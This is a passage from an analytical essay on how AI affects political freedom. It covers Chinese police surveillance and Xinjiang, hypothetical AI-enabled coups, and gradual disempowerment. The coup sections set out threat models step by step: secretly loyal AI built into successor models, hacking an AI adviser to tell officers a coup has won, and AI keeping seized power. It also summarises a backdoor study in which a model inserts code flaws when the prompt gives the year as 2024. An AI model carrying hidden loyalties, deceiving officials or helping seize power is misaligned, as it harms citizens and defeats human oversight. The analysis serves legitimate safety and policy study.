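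Censorship is also weaker in minority languages. Commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian too poorly to monitor them well, so the state is paying for models that can. Oliver Lopez, a student, tested several models for *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law*, an essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, and found that some would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian. He infers that AI polices these languages less well than most people assume. His test is only indirect evidence, because the police may have better software than the public.

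### Cameras that officers can search

ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) examined some 76,000 government procurement notices and found officials buying cameras everywhere from the largest cities to tiny hamlets, but with only partial coordination and uncertain results. The network was best at finding a particular person and much less useful for noticing people the police were not already looking for. Ryan and colleagues cite a police newspaper's report that Hangzhou's system matched a man on the street to a known fugitive in 2020 and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

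Local governments in China are now trying to upgrade their aging camera networks with AI. The Financial Times examined more than a dozen procurement documents, and The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarizes its findings. New cameras from Hikvision and Huawei contain vision and language models that can raise an alarm when a crowd forms. Officers can search recordings by typing a description, such as a woman in a red hat, instead of watching them. The upgrade is cheap because it builds on the existing network. The Insider's *FT*, a Russian summary of the same investigation, puts the cost of the first network at about 300 billion yuan, whereas the new tenders ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district.

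These documents show what the police ordered. Some of the data they collect became public through a leak in 2026. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reports that a platform built for the police in Zhangjiakou, near Beijing, held records on foreign journalists. The platform appears to have been a demonstration version, but the data were real. The entry for Sophia Yan, a former Telegraph correspondent, contained 78 records of her at a single intersection, logs of her visits to supermarkets and subway stations, and a chart of her associates.

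In November 2026 the Hong Kong police switched on face recognition across their own camera network. They told the state newspaper Global Times that they would use it for national security as well as fighting crime. They promised to delete personal data within six months and to have officers check whatever the system flagged (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*). Nobody outside the government can easily check whether the police keep these promises.

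### The police data system in Xinjiang

China used its harshest surveillance on the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang, and parts of it later spread to the rest of the country. Police in Xinjiang ran a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined records from checkpoints, cameras and phones with information that officials collected on home visits.

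Human Rights Watch obtained the officials' phone app and reverse-engineered it in 2019. The app flagged people for officials to investigate if they used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or often left by the back door. Many of these triggers seem to have been simple rules rather than predictions by a trained model, and the system needed a great many officials to supply it with data.

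According to a bulletin in a set of leaked police documents, the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for internment camps, and placed another 706 under criminal detention. The Chinese government called the documents fabricated, but outside experts judged them genuine. Human Rights Watch later analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and found that the platform had flagged some of them for studying the Quran without permission, and one for receiving four calls from a sister abroad.

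The policing platform in Xinjiang is the clearest case of software helping to take away ordinary people's freedom on a large scale. However, the platform supplied only names, and the camps also needed guards, police and a government willing to intern people who had broken no law.

### Language models as police analysts

Language models can do some of the reading and writing that intelligence officers used to do. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said it had stopped a suspected Chinese intelligence operation that had used Claude since December 2025. According to HRIC's September 2026 report, the operators had Claude write daily briefings and dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organizations and followers of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. Other users, linked to China's police and state security, asked Claude about people organizing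 commemorations of the Tiananmen killings. Many of the targets lived outside mainland China. Anthropic could see what the operators typed but not how anyone used the results.

Some of the more alarming tools are still only plans. Geedge Networks sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites in China. Internal documents leaked in 2025 show that the company was trying to use people's phone, location and social media data to profile them and predict who might become a dissident. Business Standard's *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk* reports that the work seemed to be at the research stage, and that American officials thought the company lacked the advanced chips for its most ambitious version. Another firm, GoLaxy, worked on software to answer critics with propaganda aimed at individuals.

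Other claims come from companies selling the technology. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reported that vendors at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 advertised cameras that could supposedly measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". Many local police forces announced in 2025 that they had adopted the Chinese model DeepSeek for tasks such as predicting risks. But police chiefs have a reason to sound modern, and these announcements are poor evidence that officers use the system or that it can predict risks.

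### Unrest and police purchases

The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman have made the best attempt to measure whether such systems prevent protest. They used news reports to count 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had awarded to makers of face recognition software. One contract, in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang, was for a system to cover at least 30 million people.

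Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that police bought more of this software in the three months after local unrest. A large rise in unrest (one standard deviation) was followed by a rise in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else, such as a local economic boom, might have caused both, so the researchers also used the weather, which the police cannot control, to predict unrest. From 18 weather measures, including thunder, rain and air pressure, a statistical program picked the combinations that best predicted where unrest would occur on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest that the weather helped to predict was also followed by more purchases, and the estimated effect was nearly twice as large.

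Police buy AI software where they expect trouble, so simply counting protests after a purchase would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether the same weather caused less unrest in places that already had more police AI. In a place with an average amount, a given change in the weather that made unrest more likely raised it by about 0.92 standard deviations. In a place with one standard deviation more AI, the same change raised unrest by about 0.69 standard deviations, roughly a quarter less. Where police had bought both the software and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half, but cameras alone made no difference.

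Similar software bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect on unrest, which suggests that the result for police AI doesn't simply reflect a rich or well-run local government. That result is not overwhelming, though, since it is statistically significant in only two of the four versions. News reports are also an imperfect measure of unrest. If surveillance made it harder for reporters to hear about protests, unrest might appear to fall even if it hadn't. Beraja and colleagues think this is unlikely, because they found similar results for events that censors treat differently.

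The police also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the only direct evidence that AI can reduce a government's need for enforcers, though it only shows a reduction in new hiring. The police still needed officers to analyse the AI's output and visit people's homes.

The companies also gained. Within two years of its first police contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Some were for commercial customers, probably because a contract brings money and access to police data, which the firm can use to train other products. Repression can therefore help pay for better AI, which then helps with repression. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability,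 or that repression is the main reason for its success in AI.

### Selling surveillance abroad

The firms with these contracts were also about three times as likely to begin exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than any other country. Autocracies and weak democracies are the most likely buyers, and they are especially likely to buy from China after unrest at home. In an earlier version of the research, Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in American AI exports or in China's exports of other advanced technologies.

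The Chinese company Geedge has sold its network software to Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Myanmar and Pakistan. When countries import Chinese surveillance technology, their courts, elections and other institutions tend to weaken at about the same time. The technology may not be the cause, since a government that has already decided to crack down may buy cameras as part of its plan. But importing the technology spares a ruler from having to develop it, much as importing weapons did for earlier autocrats.

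### The dictator's information problem

People who fear their ruler hide what they think, so he governs on bad information. Censorship makes this worse because it stops opponents from finding each other but also stops the ruler from learning how many people agree with them, so autocrats sometimes run secret opinion polls or let people submit petitions.

An experiment suggests that many people in China overstate their support for the Communist Party. When the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick asked people directly, more than 90 percent expressed support. They also asked people how many statements on a list they agreed with, but not which ones, so that no one had to reveal their view of the party. By comparing answers for lists with and without a statement about the party, they estimated support at between 50 and 70 percent.

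In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) replied to Harari's argument that AI favours centralized information. They argued that officials whose careers depend on the figures they report will falsify them, and that a model trained on false figures will repeat the falsehoods. Suppose a county hides its residents' complaints. The model rates the county as calm, the capital stops sending inspectors, and next year's data show even fewer problems. Democracies have biased models too, but journalists, courts and angry citizens can point out the mistakes.

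The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a Chinese company's model for scoring how politically sensitive a post is. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* that people had censored themselves for so long that the model had trouble learning what they might say in a crisis. Giving it more Weibo posts hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it considerably.

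Farrell concludes that autocracies have a hidden dependence on freer societies. The finding also suggests a workaround, because the Chinese government can collect foreign posts, and the operators Anthropic caught were already monitoring X, Facebook and Instagram. Cameras and phones also record where people go and whom they meet, which is harder to fake than an opinion. But like the Stasi's files, even perfect records of behaviour would not show who would join a crowd.

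Predicting who will rebel is also hard because few people ever do. In a city of a million people where one person in 10,000 is planning a protest, a model that is right about 99 percent of people would catch 99 of the 100 planners, but it would also flag about 10,000 people who are planning nothing. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that no improvement in computing can remove the basic trade-off. Making the model more sensitive catches more opponents, but it also leads the authorities to harass more innocent people.

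This argument about false alarms is correct, but it proves less than suggested. A second check of the same accuracy would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100, provided it did not make the same mistakes as the first, and AI could make second checks cheap. More importantly, false alarms restrain a government only if it minds them. In Xinjiang, the authorities interned thousands of people on very weak grounds. This drew foreign sanctions and criticism, but the authorities did not lose control of the region.

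Dictators may also need less information to stay in power than is sometimes claimed. A reader of Farrell's essay points out that the Communist Party has ruled since 1949, mostly without good data on public opinion, and credits its survival to a cohesive elite and close ties between party and army.

### The protests of November 2022

The largest recent test of the system came near the end of China's "zero covid" policy of strict lockdowns. On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. Many Chinese believed lockdown barriers had trapped the victims, which officials denied. Residents of Ürümqi protested the next day, and on 26 November people in Shanghai held a vigil on a street named after Ürümqi. By the end of the weekend there were protests in more than a dozen cities and on many university campuses.

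Videos spread on WeChat and Weibo faster than censors could remove them, partly because people altered the images to evade the software. Protesters also sent footage to Li Ying, a Chinese artist living in Italy, who posted it on Twitter. People who could get around the Great Firewall then copied it back into China. Many demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which people understood but which gave the censors no words to search for.

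The authorities' cameras and databases had not prevented any of this, but they were much more useful afterwards. Police filled the meeting places from 28 November and stopped people to check their phones for foreign apps. They used phone location records and face recognition to identify who had been there. Ryan and colleagues write that police visited even protesters who had covered their faces and had never spoken to an officer, and warned them not to protest again. Cao Zhixin, an editor who had attended a vigil in Beijing, recorded a video to be released if she disappeared. Police detained her in December and held her for about four months. Nobody outside the government knows how many others they detained.

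On 7 December the government lifted most of its covid restrictions. It had begun to relax them on 11 November, before the protests. By then the virus was spreading too fast for lockdowns to contain, and the economy was suffering. The protests probably hastened the change, but it is hard to say by how much.

Anastasopoulos and Lian regard the protests as a failure of the surveillance system. It did fail to warn the government in time or to keep people at home. But the protesters did not return in far larger numbers the following week, as protesters in Leipzig had in October 1989. This may be partly because the government gave way on lockdowns and partly because people knew the police could find them. Some protesters had also called for Xi Jinping, the country's leader, to step down, but the government made no concession on that demand.

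Ordinary workers still had some leverage. A few days before the fire, employees at the Foxconn factory in Zhengzhou, which assembles iPhones, fought with police over pay and covid rules. The company then offered 10,000 yuan to each new recruit who would resign and leave. The concession ended the protest but gave the workers no say in how they were governed.

### Movement, speech and worship

Strong evidence shows that digital control has reduced freedom of movement in China. Besides the checkpoints in Xinjiang, China gave everyone a health code during the pandemic, a colour on their phone that determined whether they could travel or enter a building. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of 1,317 bank customers red. Many of these customers were trying to recover frozen savings or planned to protest about them. Higher authorities later punished five officials. The episode showed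 that one official with access to the system could easily keep a person at home without using advanced AI.

Censorship limits what people can publish, and the survey experiment suggests that many people also hide their opinions in private. It is harder to tell how much AI has added, because China censored the press and jailed critics long before it had AI. The leaked lists from Xinjiang directly link the police platform to detention for religious practice. There is no comparable evidence for most other believers in China, though the dossiers on Catholic and Tibetan leaders show that the authorities are also interested in religions other than Islam.

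Someone the software wrongly flags has little chance of getting the mistake corrected. Chinese courts acquitted 418 people in 2024, a conviction rate of 99.7 percent, and the party controls the police, prosecutors and judges. Under the definition of freedom used here, this lack of recourse matters more than the accuracy of the cameras, because a perfectly accurate system would still leave people at the mercy of officials they cannot remove.

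Researchers outside China depend heavily on purchase records. Tatlow and Feng (2026) report in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* that the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, an American research group, searched more than 300,000 of these records for projects in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, looking for official phrases such as "Eliminate Unseen Threats". Researchers can use such records to establish that a police force paid for a system, but not how often officers ignore its alerts, how many arrests would have happened without it, or how many people stayed home because they thought the system was monitoring them.

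## A small group seizing power in a democracy with the help of AI

The Chinese Communist Party had ruled for more than sixty years when its police began to use AI, but a small group in a democracy would first have to take power. Nobody has yet done so with the help of AI, and the systems that might make it possible do not exist, so this case is hypothetical and the closest evidence comes from ordinary coups.

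### What an ordinary coup needs

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the country's leader. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed ones and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026.

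*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that these success rates reflect the risks plotters will accept and are a poor measure of how strong governments are, because plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk of hanging. The figures therefore don't mean that anyone who tries to seize power has an even chance. If Capozza is right, a technology that made coups easier would lead mainly to more attempts, and the share that succeeded might hardly change. Attempts are rare at present. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years, or about one per country every 25 years.

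No one seems to have a good count of how many people a coup takes, but the number can be small. About 70 young officers and soldiers began the coup that brought Muammar Gaddafi to power in Libya in 1969. A few battalions, perhaps two or three thousand soldiers, have often been enough when the rest of the army did not intervene. In Capozza's model, weapons, command and closeness to the ruler all help the plotters, but extra people do not.

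The rest of the army could stop the plotters. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* summarizes the political scientist Naunihal Singh's argument that soldiers cannot easily tell which side is winning during a coup, and that choosing the loser is very dangerous. Plotters therefore have to persuade soldiers that the coup will succeed. In 1962 the prime minister of Senegal, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power without enough support in the army, and failed.

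In rich democracies, this uncertainty works against the plotters. Only 12 of the 457 coup attempts that Powell and Thyne recorded took place in Europe. John Londregan and Keith Poole, who studied 121 countries between 1950 and 1982, found that high incomes and economic growth both made coups less likely. Habit probably matters too, since an officer who expects his colleagues to obey the elected government has good reason to obey it himself. When French generals seized Algiers in April 1961, President Charles de Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio. Many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days.

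Laws on paper may protect a government less than this expectation does. A student project described in LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* linked a weak rule of law to a higher risk of a coup. But countries whose courts placed stronger limits on the government also had a higher predicted risk, which is hard to explain. A coup in the previous five years added about 10 percentage points to the predicted risk.

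Powell and Thyne leave out "self-coups", in which a sitting leader seizes powers that the law does not give him. President Yoon Suk Yeol attempted one in South Korea, a rich democracy, on 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out, and that he had not passed the order on. Many soldiers moved slowly, citizens blocked their way, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave in about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office, it gave credit to the citizens and to the reluctance of the soldiers and police.

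### Three ways AI could reduce the need for helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, ask what would happen if plotters no longer needed people like these soldiers. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can control robots. They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies or government AI projects. Such a person might start with no plan to take over, wanting only somewhat more power.

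A single leader could have a very large AI workforce. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations a second by 2030. Nobody knows how much computation the human brain performs, but estimates range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations a second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person, though AI may not become that efficient by 2030.

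One danger is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A president is usually the formal head of the armed forces, so he could plausibly ask for military AI that obeys him. He could also use AI to replace officials who might refuse an order. In October 1973 Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than comply. The third-ranking official carried out the order that evening, and the dismissal and resignations caused a public outcry. A department staffed by loyal AI would have complied at once, with no resignations to alert the public.

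Davidson and colleagues also warn that developers could give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users and the law but works for someone else. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built a simple version by training a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. Hiding a complex political loyalty in a widely used model would be far harder with today's methods, and Davidson and colleagues think people in the company would probably notice.

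The third danger is exclusive access, where one person or a small group controls much stronger AI than anyone else has. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI later does most AI research, a lead of a few months could become very large. The head of a company might also keep the strongest systems from its employees, perhaps on security grounds.

### One path, step by step

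The table follows one route that Davidson and colleagues describe, which starts with the head of a leading AI company. For each step, it lists who could refuse to help today and why their refusal might no longer matter.

| Step | Who could refuse today | Why the refusal might no longer count |
|---|---|---|
| The company's head hands AI research over to AI | Researchers, who can resign or talk to the press | AI systems that answer only to him do their work |
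| He has these systems make the next generation secretly loyal to him | Engineers, who would notice changes to the code or training data | No person checks the work any longer |
| The army examines the new systems before it buys them | Inspectors, who can reject them | The inspectors rely on weaker AI and find nothing wrong |
| The army replaces many of its soldiers with machines | Soldiers, who might not fire on their own government | The machines run on the company's AI |
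| He orders the machines to take control of the capital | Generals, who could order their forces to stop him | The machines ignore the generals |
| He starts to govern | Officials and workers, who could go on strike | AI can do their jobs |

Any single route is less likely to work than it may sound, because every step has to succeed. If each of the six steps had an even chance, independent of the others, the plan would work about once in 64 attempts. But the steps are not independent, which raises the odds, since someone who had excellent AI advice at the first step would have it at the others too. There are also several routes. A hacker with much better tools than the defenders might seize the army's machines without building them, and a company with automated factories might secretly build its own.

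Replacing soldiers with machines would be the slowest part of an AI-assisted coup. In 2026 no army can fight without large numbers of people, and even Ukraine's drones need crews. A country would have years to notice the change. But a coup would not require replacing the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough to seize power in the past. Davidson and colleagues also expect competition between armies to push governments into using autonomous weapons before testing them properly.

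A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong points out that the plotter could not easily use people to control the AI systems while those systems were seizing power for him. Systems with goals of their own could keep the power themselves. This risk should deter a careful plotter, but an overconfident one could still do great damage.

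Some routes to a coup require no robots. In one of the report's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few senior officers hack into it and use it to tell everyone that the army supports a coup and that the coup is practically complete. In 1961, de Gaulle told soldiers in a broadcast that they did not have to follow the generals. In this scenario, each officer would instead hear from the adviser that resistance was hopeless, and would have little time to check. This may be the most believable of the military scenarios, because officers could come to depend on AI advice long before machines replaced their troops.

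An elected leader might prefer to weaken the legislature and courts gradually. Cheap AI labour would let him investigate many more opponents under laws that officials have rarely had time to enforce. Davidson and colleagues also imagine AI strategists winning him landslide victories. This is more doubtful, since AI persuades people well in experiments but its ability to decide national elections has hardly been tested.

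### Would superintelligence end democracy whoever built it?

Some writers make the much stronger claim that if superintelligence were built, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, democracy would survive only if whoever controlled the AI allowed it to. The online essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that this would be true even if the AI were perfectly obedient and its builders lived in a democracy. It imagines that DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and that the head of the programme decides to take power. The AI defeats any troops the president sends to the data centres, and the agency refuses if Congress orders it to hand over the system.

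Under the definition of freedom used here, people in that position would already have lost much of it, like the slave whose kind master leaves him alone. They could still vote, but they could no longer vote out the person with the most power.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses similar reasoning to argue against the United States racing China to superintelligence. People who favour a race assume that the winner could use superintelligence to overpower any foreign army. But whoever controlled a system that powerful could probably overpower opponents at home too, so winning the race might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

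The claim depends on one controller having no serious opposition, which is not the case in 2026. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place in early September with 53 points on the index, which combines many tests of AI ability. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Google, xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies were also building advanced models.

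Open models are somewhat further behind. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) describes a model that, according to Xiaomi, scored 46.3, about 12 points below Claude Opus 5.5. A difference in points does not convert neatly into time, but the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. A gap of that size would make it hard for one company to have abilities that nobody else could match or study.

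These facts support the critics of the claim, but only while progress remains fairly gradual. If AI research ran ten times as fast as it does now, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's rate. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive military advantage would require an extremely rapid leap, since rivals could otherwise keep up. Published models also don't show what a company has built but not released. An open model would give its users little protection if the leader had thousands of times more computing power.

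Rivals would also have to be willing to act. Most of the leading companies are American, so one government could pressure all of them or merge their work into a single project. Davidson and colleagues advise against such a merger unless it is needed to reduce other dangers. They think coups would be possible even with several leading companies, but more likely with one.

People replying to the essay also doubt that the person in charge would want to take over. One points out that Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, did not try to rule the country. The same reader argues that DARPA's staff would hand control to the government, which would probably have intervened well before then. These are fair points about how people behave today. But Oppenheimer did not have an army, and he could not have used the bomb to arrest people. AI that could replace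 soldiers and officials would tempt people in a way the bomb did not.

The essay accepts two ways democracy could survive. Progress might be slow enough, and control of AI spread widely enough, that no new generation of systems could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the superintelligence might itself protect democracy and refuse orders to end it. This second way requires AI that nobody can later persuade or retrain to drop that commitment, so people could not correct a mistake in it either. The essay's title therefore overstates its argument, which shows why a single unopposed controller of AI would be able to end democracy but cannot show that there will be one.

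### AI that obeys the law

Most proposed checks try to restore some form of refusal. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues argue for training AI to obey the law instead of a person. They warn that AI could otherwise give leaders perfectly obedient "henchmen". A law-following system would refuse to help with a coup, as a conscientious officer would. Davidson and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, a complete ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a rebellion.

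The law is often unclear when it matters most. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim to be acting legally, and an AI system would have to decide which to believe. It might not know enough to tell whether an order was part of a coup. A committee could interpret the law for it, but if the AI always obeyed the committee, the committee could use it to stage a coup. Some dangerous acts, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI system, may not be illegal. And where rulers write the laws, AI that follows the law would help them. In Xinjiang, most of the officials who interned people were following instructions.

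The training could also fail, or someone could remove it. Users have repeatedly found ways around the limits that companies put on their models, and companies often keep versions with few limits for their own research. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to require several people's approval before anyone, including the chief executive, can use such versions, and to record how people use them.

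### Sharing access and letting outsiders look

A small group would have less of an advantage if many people had equally good AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing most of AI's planning and advisory abilities with the public, or at least with all the main parties, auditors and legislators. A system that can design weapons would be dangerous whether many people had it or only one did, so they recommend giving it to several government bodies that can watch one another.

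Companies have begun to restrict access to AI for safety reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The restriction keeps these abilities away from criminals, but the public has to trust OpenAI and the people it selects. The safest policy for preventing crime may therefore leave a higher risk of a coup than other policies would.

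Outside auditors could check AI systems for secret loyalties. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This supports the report's recommendation that auditors get full access. However, the objective was fairly simple, and no AI had helped to hide it. A company whose AI was far ahead might be able to hide a loyalty from every auditor.

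Keeping a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places would make later tampering easy to detect. But it would not reveal a loyalty that someone had built into the model during training.

Fisher would give legislatures and courts their own AI so that they could examine what a much faster government was doing. He advises designing these checks on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant. The AI would help lawmakers discover abuses, but they would still need someone to enforce their decisions. In South Korea, soldiers withdrew after seeing that parliament had voted against martial law.

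### Dividing control of military machines

A government could also make sure no one person commands enough machines to take over. Each officer could control a small group of machines, as officers command troops now, or a large force could require orders from several people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. The army could buy from several suppliers and keep a remote switch for turning the machines off.

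Each of these measures has a weakness. Waiting for several approvals could lose a battle, so commanders would press for exceptions in wartime. Buying from several suppliers would provide little protection if they all designed their machines with the same company's AI. The off switch would stop a rebellious force, but plotters who controlled it could disable the forces defending the government.

A determined leader could try to remove all these checks. Davidson and colleagues accept this but think many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along, so even imperfect checks would prevent some attempts. They also think powerful people have a reason to agree on rules before any of them knows who will be able to take over. That argument will weaken once one of them has a clear lead.

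### Who set the limits in 2026

The first major dispute over these limits in the United States was between Anthropic and the Department of Defense. In early 2026 the department wanted permission to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance inside the country and fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He also said surveillance law had not caught up with the technology. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Officials replied that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operated without human involvement. They objected to a private company deciding how the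 armed forces use a lawful tool.

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to give way, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that can exclude a supplier from military contracts. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Its head, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance.

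Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

The dispute showed that a supplier can refuse a government and that a court may protect it. But it also showed how easily a government can find another supplier, much as the Chinese government found other commanders in 1989. Each side had a point about democracy. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's executives, so it would be strange for those executives to have the final say over the army. But "any lawful purpose" offers little protection if the law allows too much. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it is an internal policy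 that the department can rewrite.

Later in the year the companies themselves asked for more oversight. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Three days later Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, Trump rejected other limits on the technology. Relying on the president in this way offers little reassurance to anyone worried about a coup by a president.

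On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". An external auditor could help find secret loyalties in an AI if the company gave the auditor enough access. The reported terms cover the companies' conduct and would not stop a president from asking for AI loyal to him.

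Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*. A presidential appointee is badly placed to restrain the president, though he may be able to restrain the head of a company.

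## A free society that hands its work and decisions to AI

A democracy might also lose its freedom without anyone seizing power. In this scenario, companies, ministries and ordinary people hand one task after another to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. Elections continue, but after some decades the winners can change very little. Like the AI-assisted coup, this scenario is hypothetical.

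Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how this could happen in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately, such as by voting, boycotting companies or going on strike, but also without meaning to, because all three have so far needed people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. Companies therefore mostly make things that people want, and pay people to make them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence matters more than voting, at least in shaping what the state does, and that we overlook it because we have never had to do without it.

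### How a loss of influence spreads

Competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI, because a firm that makes people approve every decision will be slower than rivals that don't and may lose its customers. Workers and employers also have less reason to spend years on skills that a machine may soon have, which makes people easier to replace. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

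Their argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to repeat them, which roughly limited how harmful an idea could become, since a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas would weaken that limit. A small example began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make even another company's model behave like Sydney. People did much of the spreading, so the episode only hints at how ideas might spread without them.

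Politicians might still sign every law but rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. If the state also no longer needed its citizens to pay taxes or serve as soldiers and police, it would lose little by ignoring them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links through which a healthy part of society could correct the others can also spread harm. Voters might use the state to restrain companies, but companies can also use their profits to influence governments and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Solving a problem in one part of society can also move it to another. If the government supports everyone who has lost a job, people depend on it for their living just when it no longer depends on them.

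Kulveit and colleagues describe a chain of plausible mechanisms, but they neither test it nor estimate its likelihood. The argument from competition works best for companies with many rivals. A tax office or a court cannot go bankrupt, and it can keep its human staff for as long as voters will pay them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries compete too, so a state that kept its officials might fall behind one that replaced them. That pressure is real but much slower, and badly run governments have survived alongside well-run ones for centuries.

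### Four elections in one country

Imagine a democracy with 20 million voters. Its government collects 100 billion dollars a year, 80 billion from taxes on people's wages and spending, and 20 billion from companies.

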